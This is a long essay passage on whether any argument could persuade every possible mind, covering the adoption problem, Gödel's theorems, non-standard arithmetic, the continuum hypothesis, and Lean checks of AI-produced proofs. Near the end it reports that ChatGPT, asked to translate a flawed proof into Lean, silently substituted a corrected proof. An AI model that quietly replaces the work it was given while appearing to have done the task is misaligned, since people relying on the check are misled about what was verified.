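Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that could look over its own program and overrule the bad parts. In his view, an artificial mind is its program, so there is no separate mind that could treat the program as a set of suggestions. He also says that stripping a mind of all its assumptions would leave us with a rock rather than a neutral judge.

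Flipping one transistor may not be enough to make a mind really reject the claim that 91 is not prime. A system with a reversed assent signal might say "no" while reasoning and acting as if it had said "yes". If the mind can still arrange 91 pebbles in seven rows of thirteen and still knows what "prime" means, it must also refuse to infer from that arrangement that 91 is not prime. We could build in that refusal too, so Yudkowsky's conclusion stands. But each alteration tends to require others, and a mind with enough of them would hardly be able to reason.

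He also makes the argument by counting. He considers every mind that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or less. There are about two to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number with more than 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds share some feature is false if even one lacks it, so the claim has that many chances to be false. So for any given argument, we should expect at least one of these minds to reject it.

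The counting version is weaker, because the number of possible minds matters only if they can vary in the relevant way. None of them will find a largest prime, since there isn't one. Critics have also pointed out that a claim can be an exception to a pattern. Almost all primes are odd, so a prime picked at random from a long list is very likely to be odd, but that gives us no reason to doubt that 2 is both even and prime. Similarly, someone who claims to have a universally compelling argument isn't claiming to have picked it at random. The counting version puts the burden of proof on that person, while the grey man example shows how to build a mind that disagrees.

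Some possible minds would of course reject Yudkowsky's own argument. He can accept this cheerfully, because their rejection wouldn't make it false.

### Mathematics and science are no exception

Yudkowsky's argument applies to arguments on any subject, though people often bring it up in discussions of ethics and some treat it as a refutation of moral realism. A programmer could build a mind that never uses modus ponens, or one that expects an event to become less likely the more often it happens. A less strange mind might reason well about everything except the age of the Earth, which it believes is 6,000 years regardless of the geological evidence.

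The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and this isn't a matter of opinion even if some possible mind could never learn it. If the lack of an argument that persuades every mind made a subject arbitrary, then arithmetic and geology would be arbitrary along with ethics. So people who think ethics differs from arithmetic need some other reason.

A valid proof of a true conclusion does not guarantee that every mind will accept it, because the hearer must also be the right kind of mind. We therefore cannot explain why minds agree by citing only the truth of the conclusion and the validity of the proof.

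### What makes a reasoner competent?

A universally compelling argument in the *strict* sense would persuade every possible mind, including the Tortoise and the mind with the grey man inside, while one in the *weak* sense would persuade every competent reasoner. Only the strict kind is plainly impossible, and many people who object to Yudkowsky's conclusion seem to have the weak kind in mind. They think that any sufficiently capable mind would eventually accept the theory of relativity, and pointing to something that can't reason, such as a rock, doesn't answer them.

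However, the worry about winning agreement by definition applies here too, because "competent" may just mean "agrees with us". In the same way, someone could show that all competent judges of ice cream prefer vanilla by counting only people who prefer vanilla as competent. To avoid this, we need a definition of "competent" that leaves open which arguments a competent reasoner will accept.

One proposal defines competence as *a tendency to form true beliefs from a wide variety of evidence*, without mentioning modus ponens. We expect competent reasoners to use the rule because we think it leads from truths to truths and that a mind that regularly went against it would end up with false beliefs. If we were wrong about the rule, the definition would no longer favour minds that use it. Some circularity remains, since we have to use our own logic to decide which of a mind's beliefs are true. This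 matters less where observation can settle the question. For example, intuitionists and classical logicians can both check whether an eclipse happens when a mind predicted it would.

Another proposal is to define a competent reasoner as one that tends to get what it wants. A creature that wants to avoid falling off a cliff, and accepts that it will fall if it keeps walking, but never concludes that it should stop, will soon fall. This definition mentions neither logic nor truth. But a flu virus spreads successfully without accepting any arguments, so we should count only success that comes from forming beliefs and acting on them, preferably in unfamiliar situations.

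A closed mind can also help someone succeed. A salesman may sell more if no evidence could ever persuade him that his product is useless. He still needs modus ponens to catch his train and work out his commission. Practical success therefore favours minds that generally use the basic rules, but it doesn't guarantee that they will accept every good argument that uses those rules.

Both definitions allow a competent reasoner to reject something most of us accept, so neither simply means "agrees with us." Intuitionists form true beliefs and get what they want about as often as anyone else, yet they reject the classical proof about irrational powers because it doesn't identify which pair of numbers works. By either definition, then, that proof is not universally compelling even in the weak sense, although most mathematicians find nothing wrong with it.

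So we have good reason to expect competent minds to use something like modus ponens, but it doesn't follow that a mind without the rule could learn it by being told about it.

### Harry and the ravens

The Tortoise may be refusing to cooperate. In *The Question of Logic* (2024), the published text of a 1974 lecture, Kripke considers someone who is reasonable and trusting instead. Romina Birman, who earlier published as Romina Padró, named this character Harry and also named the adoption problem. Harry lacks universal instantiation, which means he has never inferred an instance from a general statement.

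*The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) adapts Kripke's conversation. Harry believes that all ravens are black. We show him a closed box with a raven inside and ask what colour it is, and he doesn't know. We then teach him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes us, but when we ask about the raven again, he still doesn't know. We point out that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is one of its instances. Harry agrees but can't see what this has to do with the raven in the box.

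Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, sets out line by line the reasoning that Harry would need. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If you accept a universal statement, accept each of its instances.
2. You accept "all ravens are black", which is a universal statement.
3. So accept each instance of "all ravens are black".
4. "This raven is black" is an instance of it.
5. So accept "this raven is black".

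Line 3 applies a principle about all universal statements to one of them. Harry can't take this step because he can't infer an instance from a general statement. Even if someone got him past line 3, he would get stuck at line 5 for the same reason. He still can't make the inference when Fiore grants him every grammatical ability he could need, including the ability to recognise universal statements and their instances.

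A Harry who had universal instantiation but lacked modus ponens would fail in a similar way. Suppose we tell him that whenever he accepts a statement A and also accepts "if A, then B", he should accept B. He can apply this to a particular case, so that if he accepts "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark", he should accept "it is dark". He does accept the first two. But to conclude that he should accept "it is dark", he would have to use modus ponens on the instruction itself.

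*Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) quotes Birman's statement of the problem, which is a dilemma. Anyone who already infers in accordance with such a principle doesn't need to adopt it, and anyone who doesn't infer that way can't adopt it. "Adopting" a principle here means accepting it and then beginning to reason by it *because* one has accepted it. Birman doesn't deny that Harry could acquire the habit in some other way, such as a lucky blow to the head.

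Kripke argued against Quine's suggestion that logical laws are hypotheses which we accept or revise like any others. He said that universal instantiation, the law that lets us infer instances from general statements, has zero "scientific fertility" as a hypothesis. An astronomer who believes that all planets move in ellipses can predict something about Mars only if she already makes such inferences. Adding the law to her theory would give her no new predictions if she does, and would not help her make the missing ones if she doesn't.

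Birman concluded that grasping a rule is not enough to make someone infer correctly, since telling Harry the rule did not help him. This counts against the view, held by many philosophers, that people infer correctly because they have grasped the rules, perhaps unconsciously, and let the rules guide them.

### Following a rule without inferring from it

In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) say that this argument fails as it stands. It assumes that following a rule requires *inferring* what to do next from a statement of the rule. If every inference involved following a rule and following a rule always required an inference, nobody could make a single inference without first making infinitely many others. So people must be able to follow some rules without such an inference. For example, a tennis player can decide to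 come to the net after first serves and stay back after second serves, and do so without working out before each point what the policy requires.

They also ask why Harry must have the ability *before* he hears the principle. Perhaps hearing it could give him, all at once, the ability to infer instances and the ability to apply the principle to itself.

But they then find a different problem with what Harry means by "all". He might have learned to say "all the biscuits on the tray are chocolate fingers" after checking each biscuit, without ever learning to infer anything about a particular biscuit from such a statement. When we tell him that *all* universal statements imply *all* their instances, he will understand our "all" in his own limited way, so he can't learn to make any inference from the sentence that his understanding of the word doesn't already allow. If hearing it does change his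 behaviour, it must have changed what he means by "all" in some way other than by informing him of a rule.

Rewording the rule doesn't help much. We could replace "everything is F" with "there is nothing that is not F", but Harry would need to understand "not" and "there is" well enough to reason correctly with them. Boghossian and Wright suggest that the problem may affect every logical word that is basic in a speaker's language, in the sense that it can't be fully explained without using it or an equivalent.

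This version seems to me more persuasive than the original, because it doesn't depend on a particular theory of how people follow rules. It may not apply to every logical word, though. Fiore describes a pupil, Carrie, who already uses modus ponens and universal instantiation but has never inferred "A or B" from A. Her teacher uses a truth table to convince her that whenever she accepts a statement, she should also accept that statement followed by "or" and any other statement. Carrie accepts "my name is Carrie", applies the rule, and concludes "my name is Carrie or 0 = 1". The rule is about sentences that contain "or", but it doesn't itself use the word. It does use "whenever" and "any", which is why the same method can't work for Harry.

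(Boghossian and Wright could reply that Carrie has learned a pattern of words and doesn't yet know what "or" means. Perhaps so, but she can now make an inference that she couldn't make before, and she makes it because she accepted the rule.)

### Training Harry

Devitt and Roberts think that Harry can acquire universal instantiation, and that philosophers have looked for the solution in the wrong place. Inferring is a skill. Psychologists distinguish *declarative* knowledge, such as knowing that a certain rule is a good one, from *procedural* knowledge, such as being able to ride a bicycle. People don't normally get from the first to the second just by thinking. High jumpers who have read a full description of the Fosbury Flop, the technique of going over the bar backwards, still have to practise it.

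Their first idea was that Harry could train himself. He would turn the principle into an instruction, "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe", and follow it until it became automatic. They conclude that this fails because the instruction doesn't tell him when to infer. He would derive facts about random ravens without concluding anything about the one in the box. A better instruction would be "if you want to know about a particular thing, and you believe something about all things of its kind, infer that it is true of this one". But this instruction is general and conditional, so he would need universal instantiation and modus ponens to follow it.

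A coach can solve this problem by telling Harry when to make each inference. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in a film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and wants to know about Alex. Then the coach says, "Infer that Alex talks," which is a simple command about one case that Harry can obey. After many such examples, Harry begins to make such inferences unprompted. Devitt and Roberts argue that he has acquired the rule rationally, since accepting the principle gave him a good reason to hire the coach.

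Birman rules out this kind of training because she requires that Harry infer as he does solely because he accepts the principle. Devitt and Roberts object that by this standard nobody could ever learn any skill by starting from a description of it. They have a point, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as "adoption". But the coach succeeds where Achilles failed because, instead of trying to persuade Harry that the conclusion follows, he gets him to draw it repeatedly until doing so becomes natural. Harry must still be able to make some inferences already in order to understand the command "infer". Devitt and Roberts accept that he would be unteachable without that understanding.

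### How much must a mind start with?

Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that adopting a rule from a statement of it requires only modus ponens and *schematic substitution*, the ability to put particular expressions into the gaps of a general pattern. This is less than full universal instantiation, because it covers only expressions in one's own language, not objects of every kind, such as ravens and planets. Anyone who speaks a language has some ability of this kind. A person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam", even on hearing it for the first time.

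Fiore gives an example of how such a limited ability can grow. Barry infers instances from general statements about *statements*, so from "all contradictions are false" he concludes that this contradiction is false. But he draws no conclusions from general statements about ravens. When someone tells him the full principle of universal instantiation, he can work through the five lines that Harry could not get through, because lines 1 and 3 are general statements about statements. He then accepts that this raven is black.

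By the definition Kripke and Birman use, Barry hasn't adopted universal instantiation, since he was already using part of it. Fiore calls Barry's change "weak adoption" and argues that this notion is more relevant to whether people can change their logic. Barry has made a large change to the way he reasons by accepting a principle and applying it.

Cohnitz and Nicolai point out that most of the changes logicians have proposed are easier than Barry's because they involve dropping a rule. Someone who stops using excluded middle doesn't need to gain a new ability to infer. So despite the adoption problem, a mind that already has some basic reasoning skills can revise its logic by argument in many cases.

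Cohnitz and Nicolai concede that a mind that starts with no inferential abilities could not adopt modus ponens. They don't count this against Quine, who never claimed that people acquired their first logic by accepting a theory. Fairbank and Hlobil conclude in their survey that the most ambitious view, that one can adopt any logical principle solely by recognising that it is correct, probably doesn't hold for every principle.

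### Where the first rules come from

A mind must therefore be making some inferences before anyone can argue with it. Devitt and Roberts suggest that humans evolved much of this ability, and that children add to it by picking up ways of reasoning that work. Our ancestors were drawing conclusions about particular cases from general beliefs long before any logician stated the rule, and other animals may do so too.

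The gears of a mechanical calculator add numbers by a definite procedure that isn't written down anywhere inside it. A modern computer does store the rules of its programs, and a programmer can change them easily, but the computer can follow them only because its hardware already works according to other rules that it doesn't store. If those rules were also in memory, the machine would need still more rules to carry them out, and so on without end, which is the same regress Achilles faced.

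The same holds for an artificial mind, however powerful. Its makers must design in the ability to apply a general statement to a case, or produce it by training. The mind couldn't pick it up later from a logic textbook, because without the ability it couldn't use the textbook, just as Harry couldn't use what we told him. If all competent minds do turn out to share the basic rules, it will be because of what formed them, since an argument for the rules could persuade only minds that already had some of them.

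Once a mind has these rules, it can learn a lot through argument. Carrie needed only one truth table to learn a new rule. But no rule would have made her accept Euclid's starting points. The first of the Tortoise's two readers agreed that Z follows from A and B but doubted that A and B were true. Achilles offered no argument to persuade him and said only that such a reader should give up Euclid and take up football.

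## Which mathematical truths would any reasoner have to share?

Someone can doubt Euclid's axioms without making a mistake in logic. Mathematicians now study geometries in which his axiom about parallel lines is false, and nobody thinks they are contradicting him. If all of mathematics were like geometry, minds could share every rule of inference and still start from different axioms.

The science journalist John Horgan, in *Is Mathematics, like Science, Pluralistic?*, printed a note by the mathematician Timothy Chow that separates two questions. Virtually all professional mathematicians, Chow says, think there is an objective answer to whether a theorem follows from given axioms. Whether the axioms are *true* is another matter, and he doubts that mathematicians will ever fully agree about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that this freedom doesn't extend to ordinary arithmetic.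 Nobody knows of an interesting alternative arithmetic in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false, for example. (The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.)

Aaronson's reply suggests ordering mathematical claims by how much a dissenter would have to give up. From the most secure to the least:

- **A finite calculation:** 91 equals 7 times 13.
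- **A search will succeed:** some fifth power is the sum of four smaller fifth powers.
- **No search will ever succeed:** Fermat's Last Theorem.
- **General arithmetic:** there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.
- **The axioms of set theory:** these describe infinite collections, some of them larger than others.

Suppose two reasoners disagree about one of these claims, and both have the idea of a whole number, which some minds might lack.

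### Calculations and searches

If two reasoners disagree about 7 times 13, they can write out the additions and compare them line by line. The first line on which they differ will be a step as simple as 7 + 7. A reasoner who still disagrees there has either made a mistake or means something else by the symbols. For example, 7 times 13 is 7 in twelve-hour clock arithmetic, but this doesn't conflict with the ordinary answer of 91 because the symbols mean something different there.

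When a search for a counterexample succeeds, a reasoner can check the result by calculation. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of four smaller ones. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so anyone who still accepts Euler's conjecture has to reject that arithmetic.

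Someone can claim that an example exists without saying how long it would take to find one. For instance, anyone who says that a million consecutive 7s occur in the decimal expansion of pi is committed to saying that a computer that keeps producing digits will eventually reach them. If the claim is true, enough time and memory would convince any doubter, but if it is false, no calculation will ever expose the mistake, because the believer can always say that the 7s come later.

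### Why two consistent theories can't both be right about a search

Suppose we met a civilisation whose theory of numbers proved that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample, though nobody there could say what it was. It might seem that their arithmetic is as valid as ours.

Suppose theory N proves "*no* number has property P" and theory S proves "*some* number has property P", where a finite calculation can check whether any given number has P. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a number has P if it encodes a counterexample. A counterexample consists of four numbers, a, b, c and n, which we can encode as the single number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ × 7ⁿ. Suppose also that each theory is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove a contradiction, and that each contains elementary arithmetic, which is enough to turn any finite calculation into a proof.

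1. Suppose that some number, *k*, did have P.
2. A finite calculation would then show that *k* has P, and N could reproduce that calculation as a proof.
3. N would therefore prove both "*k* has P" and "no number has P", which is a contradiction.
4. But N is consistent, so no number has P.

N is right, and S has proved a falsehood.

S may still never contradict itself. It can prove that 0 lacks P, that 1 lacks P, and so on for every number, while still asserting that *some* number has P. To contradict itself, S would have to prove that no number has P. It can't do this by combining the separate results for every number, because a proof is finite.

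The argument gives different results for the two theories because someone could write down and check a counterexample to N's claim, but S's claim has no counterexample of that kind. Consistency therefore guarantees that a theory is right when it proves that a search never succeeds, but not when it proves that a search does succeed.

Someone who believes S and can follow the four steps has to conclude that N is inconsistent, because they believe a number with P exists. They must therefore predict that a contradiction can be derived from N's axioms in a finite proof that anyone could check. N's supporters must predict that no such proof will ever be found.

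An intuitionist can accept the four steps because they refute a supposition without using the law of excluded middle. A follower of Priest who tolerated contradictions within arithmetic could reject step 4. Everyone else has to accept the argument, provided that N is consistent.

### What no program can prove

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that consistency is hard to establish. His theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so precise that a program can check whether a text is a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), the first theorem says that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that can be neither proved nor disproved in the system.

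Gödel assigned a number to every formula and proof, so that checking a proof became a calculation with numbers. For a system F, he then constructed a statement G that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G in F".

If F proved G, some number would encode that proof. F could check the number by calculation and so prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. But that is exactly what G states, so G is true. (F might still *disprove* G, if it is one of those theories that never contradict themselves but prove falsehoods, as S does. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement that no consistent system of this kind can either prove or disprove.)

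Gödel's second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that the proof carries out, inside the system, the reasoning from "the system is consistent" to G. If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, and we have just seen that it doesn't.

This gives a real example of S. Take the standard axioms of arithmetic and add the claim that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms. If the axioms are consistent, they can't refute this claim, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. Yet it falsely proves that the standard axioms lead to a contradiction.

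A superintelligence that runs on a computer is subject to the same limit. Consider all the arithmetical statements that it would ever assert if it ran for as long as we like. A program generates them, so if they are all true, some other arithmetical truths are missing. It might add new axioms as it learned more, but this wouldn't help, because its method of choosing them is part of the program. (Information from outside the program could in principle add something, though it is hard to see how the machine would recognise a reliable source of otherwise unprovable truths.)

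*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, cautions that a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing, for example. The incompleteness theorems set a stricter limit, since no amount of hardware removes it. But they don't imply that a superintelligence must fail at any particular famous problem, and they apply equally to human mathematicians if a program could in principle reproduce human reasoning.

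Two superintelligences might each prove truths that the other never could, but they will never contradict each other if neither asserts a falsehood. Truths that either one fails to prove still hold for both. Aaronson, who calls himself an "arithmetical Platonist", takes it for granted that any given program either halts or runs forever, whether or not some axiom system can prove which.

### General arithmetic

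Many claims in arithmetic are about infinitely many searches. The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, for example, means that a search upward from any number will eventually find such a pair. Finding another pair doesn't prove the claim, and no finite calculation could refute it.

The writer Jim Holt, one of Horgan's correspondents, asked whether anyone is a pluralist about Goodstein's theorem, which is a good test case. The theorem is about sequences of numbers. To build one, we write a number using powers of 2, with any exponents written in the same way, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², we get 3³ − 1, or 26, then 41, then 60. The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but in 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved, using infinite numbers, that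 every such sequence eventually reaches zero. Starting from 4, the number of steps needed has more than 120 million digits.

Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Goodstein's theorem can't be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. If those axioms are consistent, a reasoner can therefore add the theorem's denial to them without reaching a contradiction. Such a reasoner could even be right about the outcome of every individual search, including which ones never end.

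However, for each particular starting number, a finite calculation reaches zero, and elementary arithmetic can turn that calculation into a proof. So the reasoner must accept that the sequences from 0, 1, 2 and every other number one could name reach zero, while also holding that the sequence from *some* number doesn't. That last claim is false if the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the reasoner could be right only by counting something else as a number.

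### Do other minds mean the same numbers?

Some structures satisfy the standard axioms of arithmetic but contain more than the ordinary numbers. We can add to those axioms a name, *c*, and the endless list of axioms *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2, and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and those would all be true if *c* were a large enough ordinary number. So the enlarged theory is consistent. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has a *model*, a structure in which all its axioms are true.

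The result is a *non-standard model* of arithmetic. It contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements larger than all of these, which one can also add and multiply. In some non-standard models, Goodstein's theorem is false because the sequence starting from one of the extra elements never reaches zero.

Richard Dedekind seems to have ruled out such structures in 1888. He described the whole numbers as follows:

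- Each number has a next one, and different numbers have different next ones.
- Zero is not the next number after anything.
- Any collection that contains zero, and that contains the next number after each of its members, contains every number.

Dedekind proved that this description is *categorical*, meaning that any two structures that fit it have exactly the same form. We can match the zero of one structure with the zero of the other, then the next number with the next, and so on. In each structure, the matched numbers include zero and the next number after each matched number, so by the last condition they include every number. A non-standard model breaks that condition, because the collection 0, 1, 2 and so on includes zero and the next number after each of its members but leaves out the extra elements.

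The standard axioms allow those elements because they apply the last condition only to collections definable in the language of arithmetic. Dedekind's condition covers *any* collection, so his theorem doesn't show that another mind has our numbers unless that mind means what we do by "any collection". A mind that recognised fewer collections could accept all of Dedekind's conditions and still have a non-standard structure. Harry had a similar problem with "all", and adding another sentence helps no more here than it did there.

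Charles Parsons suggested in 1990 that two speakers can establish that their numbers have the same structure by talking to each other. Each accepts induction for every property they come to understand, including properties the other speaker describes. In their combined language, they can then prove that Dedekind's matching pairs all of one speaker's numbers with all of the other's. This is a reasonable account of how mathematicians reassure one another, but it assumes they already understand each other's words.

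Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can carry out addition in a non-standard model of the standard axioms of arithmetic. So if a creature adds its numbers by following a definite procedure, they are the ordinary numbers. A sceptic may ask whether the creature's procedures end after an *ordinary* finite number of steps, but the sceptic needs the ordinary meaning of "finite" even to state that doubt.

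In practice, this doubt matters less than it seems. Some non-standard models have exactly the same true sentences of arithmetic as the ordinary numbers, so a mind that somehow meant one of these would share every arithmetical truth we can state. If it instead meant a structure in which Fermat's Last Theorem was false, we could ask it to write down the counterexample, and it would never finish. We can't be certain that another mind means our numbers, but we can't be certain that other people do either.

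### The continuum hypothesis

Set theory is the study of collections in general. According to *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025), its standard axioms, ZFC, provide a foundation for all of mathematics. Unlike arithmetic, they leave open a question that may have no single answer.

Two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are therefore as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. In 1874, Georg Cantor showed that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers, which are all the numbers on a continuous line (Koellner 2011, *The Continuum Hypothesis*). In a later proof, he supposed that all the real numbers were listed as decimals. Using only 4s and 5s, we can write a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second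 in its second digit and so on. This decimal is not on the list, so the list is incomplete and there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers.

If ZFC is consistent, it can't settle the continuum hypothesis. Gödel proved in 1937 that ZFC can't refute the hypothesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. He showed that any universe of sets that obeys ZFC contains one made up only of sets that can be built in stages by explicit definitions. This inner universe also obeys ZFC, and the continuum hypothesis is true in it. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove the hypothesis either. His method, called *forcing*, adds new sets to a universe in a way that keeps ZFC true. Cohen used it to add so many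 real numbers that some infinite sizes fell between the size of the set of whole numbers and the size of the set of real numbers.

Both methods keep the whole numbers the same, so adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC doesn't let us prove anything new about them. Suppose ZFC and the continuum hypothesis together prove a statement A about whole numbers. Any universe that satisfies ZFC has a slimmer version that satisfies both ZFC and the continuum hypothesis, so A is true in the slimmer version. The two universes have the same whole numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, so A is also true in the original. A is therefore true in every universe that satisfies ZFC, which means ZFC alone can prove it. The same argument works for the negation of the hypothesis, using Cohen's larger universe.

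So if one reasoner adds the continuum hypothesis to ZFC and another adds its denial, neither gains any new theorems about whole numbers. They will never disagree about the result of a search or about Goodstein's sequences, and neither can accuse the other of a hidden falsehood like the one in S. They differ only in their claims about infinite collections of real numbers.

This is true only of the continuum hypothesis and statements like it. Some axioms that assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets do have consequences for arithmetic. One of them implies that ZFC is consistent, meaning that no search will find a contradiction in it.

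### One universe of sets or many

Gödel thought that the continuum hypothesis was either true or false, even though the known axioms don't decide it, and he suspected that it was false. In *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947, revised in 1964), he argued that this shows only that the axioms describe sets incompletely. He thought mathematicians could discover further axioms, either by reflecting on the idea of a set or by judging an axiom by how much it explains, as physicists judge hypotheses.

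W. Hugh Woodin has pursued this programme further than anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes how he used a network of results to argue against the hypothesis, and how a parallel case can be made for it. Woodin has since turned to an axiom he calls "V = Ultimate-L", which would make the hypothesis true. When a mathematician this able changes direction, the evidence is far from decisive, though there may still be an answer to find.

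The mathematician and philosopher Joel David Hamkins argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* that there are many distinct concepts of set, each with its own universe. The continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others, and he thinks our detailed knowledge of where it holds is the answer to the question of whether it is true. He thinks it is too late to settle the question with a new, obviously true axiom, because mathematicians have so much experience with both kinds of universe that an axiom ruling out one kind would no longer seem obvious to them.

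Mark Balaguer reached a similar mathematical pluralism from a puzzle about knowledge. If mathematical objects exist outside space and time, it is hard to see how anyone could find out about them. In *Platonism and Anti-Platonism in Mathematics* (1998), he proposed that all the mathematical objects that could exist do exist. Every consistent theory then correctly describes some of them, so a mathematician needs only to avoid contradictions.

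If Gödel is right, an alien species that accepts the continuum hypothesis and one that rejects it can't both be correct. For Hamkins and Balaguer, they may just be describing different sets. I find the pluralists more persuasive about this case, because the two species would agree on every result about whole numbers and each could build a model of the other's universe inside its own. It is less clear that pluralism should extend to arithmetic. S is consistent, so on Balaguer's view it correctly describes *something*, but this has to be a non-standard structure. Balaguer can say that S is still wrong about the numbers we have in mind. Hamkins is more radical. He thinks that even our idea of "finite" may depend on which universe we are in, though he needs a good deal of ordinary finite reasoning to make the case. (Whether pluralism suits ethics is a separate question.)

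### Sharing only what follows from what

A cautious person might say that reasoners need to share only facts about which theorems follow from which axioms. Horgan mentions a version of this view, which the mathematician John Hosack calls "deductive pluralism".

The view that there is always an objective fact about whether a theorem follows from given axioms assumes more than it seems to. A theorem follows if a search for a proof will succeed, and it doesn't follow if no search ever will. So anyone who holds this view has already accepted that some facts about infinite searches are objective.

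In particular, people who hold the cautious view have accepted that there is a fact about whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. If the theorem had a counterexample, checking it would give a proof in elementary arithmetic that one exists. If it has none, elementary arithmetic doesn't prove that one exists, because it proves only truths. So the theorem is true exactly if "there is a counterexample" doesn't follow from elementary arithmetic. People who hold the cautious view therefore can't treat the theorem as true in one mind's arithmetic and false in another's.

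An even more cautious view would count only facts about what *does* follow from a set of axioms. Minds would then share every proof that any of them found, but not facts about which theories are consistent. Without those facts, it would be hard to say why one set of axioms is worth exploring and another is worthless. This view must specify the rules of inference along with the axioms, because intuitionists accept fewer proofs than classical mathematicians do.

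### What a machine-checked proof settles

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, which an unreleased model had largely produced. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

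Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, and worried mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

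Lean applies the same standard to every proof, whether a human, a machine or an alien wrote it, and whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Formal checking also exposes errors in human work. The start-up Axiom Math converted the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, into formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers in the process.

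If the checker works properly, a successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what its authors claim. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the software company noze, makes this point about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs.

The check doesn't show that the accompanying *written* proof is right either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement to translate into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors instead of translating the one it was given. Someone who saw only that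 Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was fine.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that it announced in September. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

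Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to promote Lean, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

A reasoner can also accept that a proof was checked correctly but reject the axioms it relies on. Lean's standard axioms include a version of the axiom of choice, from which Lean derives the law of excluded middle, so an intuitionist may agree that the check was correct and still not believe the theorem. Someone who regards infinite sets as a fiction can also object, because Lean's system is at least as strong as ordinary set theory.

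But the argument about N and S limits that objection. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of code. An alien mathematician might think that most of the objects in that proof don't exist, but if it agreed that the underlying system was consistent, it would still have to accept that nobody will ever find a counterexample to the theorem.

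## Would other intelligences form the same mathematical ideas?

An alien mathematician who would accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may never have thought of the theorem. A mind with no interest in powers of whole numbers would have no reason to ask about their sums.

Simple mathematical ideas can go unnoticed for a very long time. Mathematicians came up with the idea of a group only in the nineteenth century. A group is roughly a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. The cube had the same twenty-four rotations in Euclid's day, and he could have understood the definition, but no one proposed it for another two thousand years.

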